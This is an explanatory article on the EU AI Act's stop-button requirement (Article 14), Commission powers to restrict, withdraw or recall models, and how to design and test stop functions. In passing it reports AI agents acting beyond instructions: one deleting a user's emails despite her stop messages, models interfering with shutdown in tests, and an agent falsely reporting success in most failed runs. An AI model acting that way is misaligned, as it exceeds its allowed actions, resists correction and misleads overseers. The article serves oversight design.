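# The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement and whether EU law requires that frontier AI models can be shut down

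## Background: systems, models and the different ways the law can make AI stop

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. Some rules cover finished products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others cover the large models inside those products, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

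One of the Act's product rules, Article 14, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated version of 27 July 2026). Article 14 alone gives no reason to think that a frontier model (the everyday name for the most capable models) must have one too, since it covers high-risk AI systems and a model on its own is not a system. But the Act has separate rules for models, and the Commission has powers over the companies that supply them. It is less clear whether these rules and powers together require developers to be able to shut a frontier model down.

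The question became practical in July 2026, when an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI called the event an unprecedented security incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that US lawmakers were proposing that developers build in a "kill switch". In September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not mention shutting models down, which is a different measure.

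### Models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The list does not define "AI model". It defines only the general-purpose AI model, which is an AI model that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cite one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, to explain how models and systems relate. According to that recital, a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are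 added.

Suppose a software company licenses a large language model from its developer and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool to use in hiring. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market. The software company is the provider of an AI system, and is also a downstream provider under the Act because its system integrates a model. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority in its business.

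A stop button in the CV tool halts the ranking of applicants at the supermarket chain, but the model keeps answering requests from every other product that runs on it. If the developer switches off the model instead, the CV tool and all those other products stop working, whether or not the supermarket wants that. A law can therefore require a stop button in the tool without requiring that the model can be shut down.

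The tool in the example has a use that the Act treats as high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III covers eight areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and lists particular uses within each; these are the "stand-alone" high-risk systems. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one. Not every system used in a listed area is high-risk; the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that some systems in employment or law enforcement are not. Most AI products are not high-risk either. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

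The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems depend on the context of use, while its rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however it is used. A very capable model is therefore classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the closest category EU law has to a frontier model, and not as a "high-risk AI system", however dangerous it may be. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

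Since capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions). The Commission, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model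 below that threshold, based on criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools.

Article 53 imposes documentation and transparency duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission expects these providers to address loss of control, among other risks, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

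A developer that puts its own model into its own chat application must follow both the rules for models and any rules that apply to the application as a system. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. The boundary between model and system is less clear than these separate duties require. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms from earlier machine learning fit large language models poorly, and proposes new definitions partly because laws such as the AI Act give model providers and system providers distinct obligations. The boundary matters for a safeguard like a stop function because someone has to decide whether it belongs in the model, in the software around it, or in both.

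### Three questions about stopping a model

"Does the law require a kill switch?" runs together several things that a legislature can require separately. For a frontier model there are three questions:

1. Must the developer be able to shut the model down? This concerns a shutdown capability, a technical ability that the developer maintains to stop every copy of the model under its control.
2. Must the developer actually stop the model, or stop supplying it, in certain conditions, for example when it can no longer keep the risks acceptable?
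3. Can a public authority demand that the developer stop it?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. Article 14, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, but its stop-button clause does not list the situations in which they must do so. A rule could also require a developer to stop supplying a dangerous model and let the developer decide how.

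The ability to shut down a model and the authority to order its withdrawal are also separate in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reported that OpenAI had told Democratic members of the US House of Representatives about this work in September 2026. Constantin compared it with the EU's power, available since August, to have a model withdrawn from its market. OpenAI was describing something it would be able to do, whereas the EU power is one that an authority may use, and it would exist even if no developer had ever rehearsed a shutdown. Keeping the means of withdrawal ready may be sensible engineering advice for a provider that may one day have to take a model off the market. Whether it is also a legal duty depends on what the Act requires of model providers before any request arrives.

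### Interrupt, disable, restrict, withdraw, recall

The Act uses several verbs for making AI stop, and they differ in what they act on.

| Verb | What it acts on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | A high-risk AI system (Article 14) | The person overseeing the system brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 3 has no definition. |
| Disable | An AI system | Article 3 has no separate definition; disabling a system's use is one form of recall. |
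| Restrict | A model (Article 93), among other things | To limit its "making available on the market". Article 3 defines that phrase for systems and models alike, as supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. |
| Withdraw | An AI system (defined in Article 3(17)); a model (Article 93, with no definition) | For a system: any measure meant to keep a system that is already in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". |
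| Recall | An AI system (defined in Article 3(16)); a model (Article 93, with no definition) | For a system that deployers already have: any measure meant to get it back to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. |

Withdrawal applies to copies or access that customers do not yet have. Recall applies to those already in use, so only recall comes close to switching something off.

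Both definitions cover AI systems only. Yet the European Commission's *Article 93* text lets the Commission request that providers restrict the making available of "the model", withdraw it or recall it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not fill this gap. It changed Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of a safety component and adding definitions for two sizes of company. In the amended version at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, points 16 and 17 still refer to AI systems, and no other point defines withdrawal or recall for a model.

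The natural response is to apply the system definitions to models by analogy. This works well enough for withdrawal, because "making available on the market" already covers models. Recall is more awkward, because its definition concerns systems supplied to deployers, and a deployer is by definition someone who uses an AI system. The direct customers for a bare model are mostly downstream providers, like the software company with the CV tool, so a word-for-word transfer would miss them. "Taking out of service" also fits badly, since the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems. The remaining option is disabling the use of the model, which for a model on the developer's own servers would presumably mean cutting off access. That is a plausible reading of "recall the model", but it is an inference.

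The gap matters less for some products. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, responsibility for most AI systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model. A decision to withdraw or recall one of those systems, such as a developer's own chat application, would use terms that the Act defines.

Regnier's "we can" also slightly simplifies the procedure. Under Article 93, the Commission requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

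### When the rules apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to stand-alone systems. It moved the dates for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for models. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the old and new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

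| Rules | Apply from | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Those duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Same |
| Commission enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| High-risk rules, including Article 14, for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

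According to the Omnibus's recitals, the delay happened because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove compliance before the standards and guidance were finished.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The stop-button requirement will apply to a CV-ranking tool in another year, and to AI inside a medical device later still. A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Article 14 no longer directly covers machinery, where emergency stops are most familiar. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation,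 to apply by 2 August 2028.

The rules for models are further along. For a year, providers had duties that the AI Office could not enforce, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. This happened because the Act's chapters apply from different dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter on models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not. Article 93 is in another chapter, which applied from the general date of 2 August 2026.

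Since that date the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require risk mitigation, request a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. The first formal step came in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent binding information requests to model providers. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Regnier's statement in September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" was a fair description of the model rules, but the part of the Act containing the stop-button requirement was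 still more than a year from applying.

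## What Article 14 and the linked duties require of a high-risk system

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The first four are to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), interpret its output correctly, and override that output or decide not to use the system at all. The fifth, point (e), is the stop-button requirement. In the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system "to come to ...". All five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

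People can disagree about nearly every phrase in that clause, but the three paragraphs before it settle some points. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The stop function therefore has to work on the running system, and a review before launch or an audit afterwards cannot replace it. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph puts particular weight on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and cybersecurity.

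Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

TheSENTINEL phrase "when technically feasible" limits only the duty to build the measure into the system. A provider that cannot build in a stop button must still identify a procedure for the deployer, such as disconnecting the system from the equipment it controls. It is less clear whether a provider could leave the job to the deployer merely because that is cheaper. The words "either one or both" seem to allow it, but paragraph 4 also requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can do the five things it lists. A system with no built-in means of interruption would often fail that test, especially if it runs on the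 provider's servers, where the deployer cannot cut the power.

### Where the wording came from

The phrase "stop button" appeared in an EU expert paper more than two years before the Commission proposed the Act. In December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel the Commission had set up that June, published draft ethics guidelines with a list of questions for developers. One question, under the heading "Governing AI autonomy", was whether the developer had planned a "stop button" for particular kinds of AI, namely self-learning systems and systems that make decisions on their own.

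The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented its final guidelines in April 2019. Companies then tried out the list of questions until December. The group's revised checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), has a question about "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". This wording is close to the law. The question applies to AI systems in general, accepts a procedure instead of a button, and includes a safety condition. The checklist was voluntary, and the group warned that using it did not guarantee a system's compliance. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had come out a few months earlier, and the proposal for a binding law followed in 2021.

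EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints the Commission's 2021 proposal beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The Commission's version of point (e) already covered intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it through a "stop" button or similar procedure, but it did not mention safety. Read literally, it would have been satisfied by a switch that cut the power halfway through a task.

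Parliament's amendments to the clause added the words about coming to a halt in a safe state. They also added an exception for cases where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.

| Parliament's change in 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The system must be able to halt in a safe state | In the law, word for word |
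| Exception where interference adds risk or harms performance | Not in the law |
| The list of abilities applies as "proportionate" as well as "appropriate" | In the law |
| Oversight must take account of risks, level of automation and context | In the law, reworded, in paragraph 3 |
| Overseers need AI literacy, support and authority | Not in Article 14, but Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with competence, training, authority and support |
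| Oversight must also address risks to the environment | Not in Article 14 |
| Oversight must allow a thorough investigation after an incident | Not in Article 14 |

The final text does not explain why the exception was dropped. On a strict reading, the legislators knew of the exception and left it out, so a provider cannot omit a stop function by arguing that stopping is dangerous. On a looser reading, the exception was no longer needed, because a dangerous halt does not leave the system in a safe state and the provider has to design another way to stop it.

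When stopping the system adds risk, the two readings have much the same effect, because under both the provider has to look for a safer way to stop it. The readings differ when stopping only reduces performance. The final clause does not let a provider leave out a stop function on the grounds that interruptions would make the product work less well. A provider could still try to argue that the loss of performance makes the function disproportionate, but that would be close to asking for an exception that Parliament proposed and the law does not contain.

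### Whether a full stop is always necessary

The phrase "intervene ... or interrupt" is ambiguous. It could mean that a provider may offer only a lesser form of intervention, such as slowing the system down or correcting its settings, and leave out the full stop. Or it could mean that overseers must have both options and can choose between them. A rule that hotel guests must be able to pay by card or in cash has the same ambiguity. A hotel that takes only cards could say that it complies, since its guests can do one of the two, but most guests would understand the rule to mean that the choice is theirs.

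The Act's recital on human oversight favours the second reading. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk systems should include, as appropriate, mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", or stop the system "if it does not ...". On this account, the overseer decides whether to stop the system, and can stop it only if it has a way of being stopped. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so this is good evidence of what point (e) means but does not add a second requirement.

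Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a firmer view in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It reads point (e) as requiring a mechanism or a procedure for deactivating the system, or both, and says a system must have a means of "immediate deactivation" however autonomous it is. The guide is not legally binding, and the agency offers it as practical help until European technical standards are ready.

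AESIA applies this to two hypothetical products: a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive, and a smart insulin pump. In both, a person approves each proposal before it takes effect. The pump still needs a stop function even if a doctor can refuse every dose, because refusing a dose falls under point (d), which covers the decision whether to rely on the system's output, while point (e) concerns the running system. In the hiring example, the supermarket manager uses point (d) when ignoring a bad ranking and point (e) when halting the tool before it ranks the next thousand applicants.

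AESIA's guide goes beyond the Act by describing the stop as "immediate", a word that Article 14 does not use. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, which some systems need time to reach. A provider that followed the guide too literally could therefore build a stop that acts too fast to meet the Act's requirement.

No court has had reason to settle this question, since Article 14 does not yet apply. A provider that builds both a way to intervene in the system and a way to stop it complies on either reading. A provider that offers only partial intervention relies on the reading that recital 73 and the Spanish supervisor's guide both count against.

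### Buttons, procedures and safe states

The law puts "stop" in quotation marks and accepts "a similar procedure", so the control doesn't have to be a physical button. A menu command, a switch in an administrator's dashboard or a written sequence of steps could all qualify. Who can use the control matters more than its form. Article 14 gives the people assigned to oversight the ability to stop the system, and under Article 26 the deployer assigns those people. A control that only the provider's engineers can reach therefore does not meet the requirement. AESIA makes the same assumption when it includes manuals on how the deployer can interrupt the system among the documents a provider should prepare.

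It is less clear whether telephoning the provider's help desk counts as a "similar" procedure, because the overseer can start it but someone else has to finish it, perhaps the next morning. A procedure similar to a stop button presumably has to let the person who sees the problem act on it directly, since that is what makes a stop button useful. This reading rests on the word "similar" alone, and the Act sets no time limit that would confirm it.

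Recital 73 says that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot itself override and that it responds to the human operator. This matters more as systems grow more capable, because an AI agent with permission to edit files and change settings could in principle interfere with the process meant to halt it. The recital says "should" and "where appropriate", and Article 14 does not repeat the point. Still, Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and it is hard to see how they could do that if the system could disable its own stop function.

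The Act does not define "safe state", but the term clearly does not always mean "off". If an AI system controls the traffic signals at a busy junction, cutting its power might leave the signals dark, whereas a safe state might be a fixed timetable or flashing amber lights. The problem is more serious for the insulin pump, because a patient who depends on it may come to harm if it stops. If the CV tool automatically sends rejections to everyone in the bottom half of its ranking, an interruption halfway through could leave a batch of rejections waiting to go out, based on an incomplete list. Its safe state would presumably include holding those messages until a person has looked at them.

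The safe-state condition covers the system, but the activity it supports may also need protecting. AESIA therefore pairs deactivation with a business continuity plan, so that a hospital or benefits office can restore the process the system was supporting. Article 14 does not expressly require such a plan, although a deployer without one may hesitate to press the stop button.

The clause does not require some things that people associate with a kill switch. An interruption need not be permanent, and the provider does not have to delete anything or have a remote switch that would stop the product for every customer at once.

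A stop function also depends on someone noticing when to use it. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that deployers and the people affected by automated decisions may wrongly assume that human operators will always catch a system's errors, which can lead them to rely on the system too much. The other items in Article 14's list partly address this, since an overseer who can detect anomalies and resist automation bias is more likely to stop the system in time. EDPS adds that if lawmakers start from simplistic assumptions about how oversight works in practice, the duties they impose on providers and deployers may be unclear or insufficient. Point (e) is open to that criticism because it does not specify how quickly the system must stop, what form the safe state should take, or which signs should prompt an overseer to act.

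### How far "as appropriate and proportionate" goes

Overseers must be able to do the five things on the list "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording permits two readings: this limit affects only the form of the stop function, or it allows a provider to omit the function entirely. If an ability is not appropriate for a given system at all, the natural conclusion is that its provider may leave it out.

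There are probably few such systems. One example might be a tool that marks a single exam essay when a teacher asks it to, takes two seconds and then sits idle. Closing the program may be a sufficient stop function, because there is hardly anything to interrupt. If the same tool marks ten thousand essays overnight and sends the grades straight to the students, the case for a proper stop function is strong, because the tool may have sent thousands more grades by the time a teacher sees the first wrong one. The two uses differ in autonomy and context, which are among the factors providers must consider under paragraph 3.

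AESIA uses two common terms for these degrees of autonomy. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can reverse the result later. The agency usually recommends the first for high-risk systems, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to undo. If a provider chooses the second, the stop function matters more, because no one approves each action beforehand.

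AESIA insists on a deactivation mechanism at every level of autonomy, which leaves almost no room for a system without one. This is sound advice to builders, since a basic stop function usually costs little to add, but it goes too far as a reading of the law because it ignores the limit that the legislators placed on the whole list. A provider that leaves the function out should still expect to explain why in terms of risk, autonomy or context, and a lack of customer demand would not be such an explanation.

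### The duties to stop a system

Point (e) requires only the ability to stop the system; the duties to act are in other articles. If a supermarket's CV tool had a flawless stop function, and the supermarket watched the tool discriminate for a month without using it, nobody would have breached point (e).

| Article | Who has the duty or power | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Supplying a high-risk system | The system must reach the deployer with a way to intervene or interrupt |
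| 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not comply with the Act | Immediate correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk | Notice to the provider or distributor and to the authority, and suspension of use |
| 79 | National authority | Finding, after an evaluation, that a risky system does not comply | An order to correct, withdraw or recall the system |

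The European Commission's *Article 20* text requires a provider to act immediately once it considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has supplied does not conform to the Act, even if no one is in danger. The provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". A provider that can fix the fault quickly may therefore never have to stop the system. The provider must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, importers and authorised representatives. If the system also presents a risk and the provider learns of it, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

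A high-risk system whose stop function is missing or broken does not conform to Article 14, so the provider has to take corrective action under Article 20 even if the system has never harmed anyone. The deployer's overseers control the stop function, whereas the provider disables a system under Article 20, possibly for hundreds of customers. Article 20 does not specify how. The provider can cut off access to a product on its own servers, but it may have to ask customers who run the software on their own machines to stop using it or send it back.

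The deployer's duty is the closest to a requirement to switch the system off. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires a deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system *as instructed* may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". The supermarket in the example would have to suspend the CV tool if it had reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, was ranking women lower because they are women. It could use the stop function or tell its staff not to open the tool. The article does not specify how long the suspension must last.

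After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The sentence imposing this duty does not mention suspension, but in most cases a serious incident will also give the deployer reason to think that further use is risky, which separately triggers the duty to suspend use. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend presumably still applies to them.

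Article 26 also contains one stop duty that leaves no room for judgment. It applies when police use biometric identification after the event, for example to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. The police must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system for that search immediately and delete the personal data connected with it.

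National authorities intervene when companies do not act, or when the authority learns of a problem first. Under the European Commission's *Article 79* text, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if other EU product law sets a shorter period. The company must take the corrective action for every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

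If the company does not adequately fix the problem in that time, the authority must provisionally prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It must also tell the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans.

An order under Article 79 requires both a breach and a risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, so authorities can already issue such orders, but they cannot yet treat a missing stop function as the breach.

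### Who does what, and the fine

Before the sale, the provider decides which oversight measures the system needs, builds them in or passes them to the deployer with instructions, and documents how the stop function works. The deployer chooses the overseers, and Article 26 requires that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an employee who needs a director's signature to halt the system cannot really interrupt it. Beyond that, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources when implementing the provider's measures.

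Under Article 99 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, national authorities can fine a provider that supplies a high-risk system without the oversight measures of Article 14 or fails to take corrective action. They can also fine a deployer that breaches Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two amounts.

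## Building and testing a stop function

Article 14 requires a way to halt a high-risk system safely and leaves nearly all the engineering to the provider. A European standard is supposed to supply the detail, but it is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft (prEN 18229-3), has clauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on the transition to a safe state. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

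Following the draft gives a company no legal protection yet, because a company is presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard cited there covers quality management. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by WITNESS, a group that sits on the standards committees, gives early 2027 as the date for the rest. Until then, a builder can use the outline of the draft, the guide by the Spanish supervisor AESIA, and the example of machinery safety, which has had stop buttons for far longer.

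The design steps have a natural order because each choice limits the next. The builder names the harm, defines the safe state, chooses what to cut, decides who may cut it and on what signal, sets a time limit, plans the fallback, then tests the result and keeps records.

### Start from the harm

A tool that ranks CVs and sends rejections does its harm when the rejections go out, so the ranking can continue briefly as long as the stop function blocks the messages. An agent that handles a company's purchasing might do harm by paying the wrong supplier, so the stop has to take effect before the payment.

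Listing specific harms like these is more useful to a builder than settling for "anything unexpected", because each specific harm suggests a warning sign and a deadline. But nobody foresees every harm, so it also makes sense to have one general stop that works whatever has gone wrong.

Some harms don't belong on the list. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide for machine builders, calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the main ways of reducing risk. If a builder expects the purchasing agent to pay the wrong supplier every week, the remedy is to take away its payment rights rather than rely on someone to stop it each time.

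### Safe states for a machine, a batch and an agent

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop, which the trade magazine Control Design explains using the American standard NFPA 79. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and lets the machine coast to rest. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power available afterward.

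The right category depends on what the machine is doing. A saw blade may keep spinning for a while after someone cuts the power, so it is safer to brake the blade first (category 1). A robot arm holding an engine block over a workbench may need power to keep its grip, so category 2 may suit it better. A document about emergency-stop devices, hosted on the European Commission's site, describes the aim as stopping hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". Article 14's safe-state condition has much the same purpose.

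If a bank's AI system is scoring 40,000 loan applications overnight, cutting the power halfway through harms nobody immediately. The harm can come in the morning, if staff mistake the partial batch for a complete one or the letters go out automatically. A safe state here means that the system produces no new scores, releases none of the existing ones and marks the file as incomplete. The bank could keep the existing scores if each depends only on its own application, but a partial ranking is useless because each place depends on all the others. If the input data is faulty, the bank should hold back the entire batch.

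A software agent is the hardest case. Suppose an agent arranging a business trip has paid for the flight and asked a hotel for a room, but has not yet told the traveller. Killing its process would be the software version of a category 0 stop. The hotel would still have the request, any scheduled jobs the agent had created would still run, and there might be no record of what it did. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish or undo its current action, start no others, and then lose its access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent with the session open so that a person could inspect it and take over.

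A pause is usually enough when the overseer is unsure what the agent is doing, and a category 1 stop suits an ordinary mistake. An immediate stop is better if an attacker may have taken over the agent, because its current action may be the harmful one. In each case, the agent is in a safe state only when neither it nor anything it started can act, and someone can see what it left unfinished.

### What to cut

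| What to cut | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Everything else carries on | The system may repeat the mistake a second later |
| One task | Other users keep working | A fault common to all tasks continues |
| Tool access, such as the ability to send, pay or delete | The agent can no longer act, and its session stays open for inspection | Bad advice still reaches users, and requests already sent still take effect |
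| The whole service | It works even if nobody knows the cause | It interrupts everyone, so people hesitate to use it |

Blocking a single output is an override, which Article 14 lists separately from stopping the system, so a provider should not rely on it as the stop function. For agents, the best default is usually to cut off tool access, because software between the agent and its tools can refuse every request, whatever the agent is trying to do.

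*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a filter of this kind, in which a language model sorts tools by what they can do and the user's rules apply to each category. In a simulation of "never" rules, the filter failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Any filter that tries to block only dangerous actions is subject to such errors. A stop function can avoid them by blocking everything, because it then doesn't have to judge which tools are dangerous.

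The main stop button should cut broadly, and the finer options should not be on the same screen. An overseer who has to choose among all four cuts loses time while an agent deletes files. Under the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, a single human action should start an emergency stop (ISO, 2006).

### Who may stop the system, and on what signal

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the user keeps sending messages while the agent goes on issuing commands. The deletions ended only when Yue ran to the computer and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like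 She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue's messages were just more text for the agent to process. A stop function has to act on the software around the model, so that it works however the model responds. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the control out of the model's reach. The incident also shows the value of a machinery rule that emergency stops must be available, as Motor Control Warehouse puts it, "at all positions where it might be necessary to operate them". People who supervise an agent from their phones need a working stop control there.

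The builder also has to choose what signal will prompt someone to use the stop function. The draft European standard has clauses on three kinds of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and review after the event. Continuous monitoring needs no alarm system, but someone has to stay attentive for hours. Intervention after an alert depends on how well the trigger detects problems. Review after the event can work for the bank's overnight batch if it happens before any letters go out, but it is too late for an agent that deletes things.

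An agent's own reports are a poor trigger for a stop function. *CURA* (2026) tested a computer-use agent, which operates desktop software as a person would. The agent claimed that it had completed the task in 64 of its 71 failed runs, and it reported failure in none of them. *CURA* estimates the risk of failure from the agent's observed behaviour, and the operator sets a limit on false alarms beforehand. Its alarms gave a median warning of 31 steps.

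Such an alarm could also trigger the stop automatically. This would be faster than relying on a person, but each false alarm would interrupt good work. An automatic stop alone would not satisfy Article 14, which requires that *people* can stop the system, so the system should have a manual stop as well.

The deployer can reserve the stop control for trained overseers or give it to everyone who works with the system. Wide access makes it more likely that someone acts in time, but it also leads to more needless stops. For most agents, a sensible compromise would be to let everyone trigger a pause that causes little disruption and to reserve the full stop for trained overseers.

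### When nobody notices, or nobody dares

A stop function doesn't help if the overseer thinks nothing is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied this problem with 36 people, who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

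Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a deployer learns little by asking overseers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

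Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks from six people is very weak evidence, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure.

Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners caught 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a hospital or bank choosing overseers should put knowledge of the work ahead of experience with AI agents.

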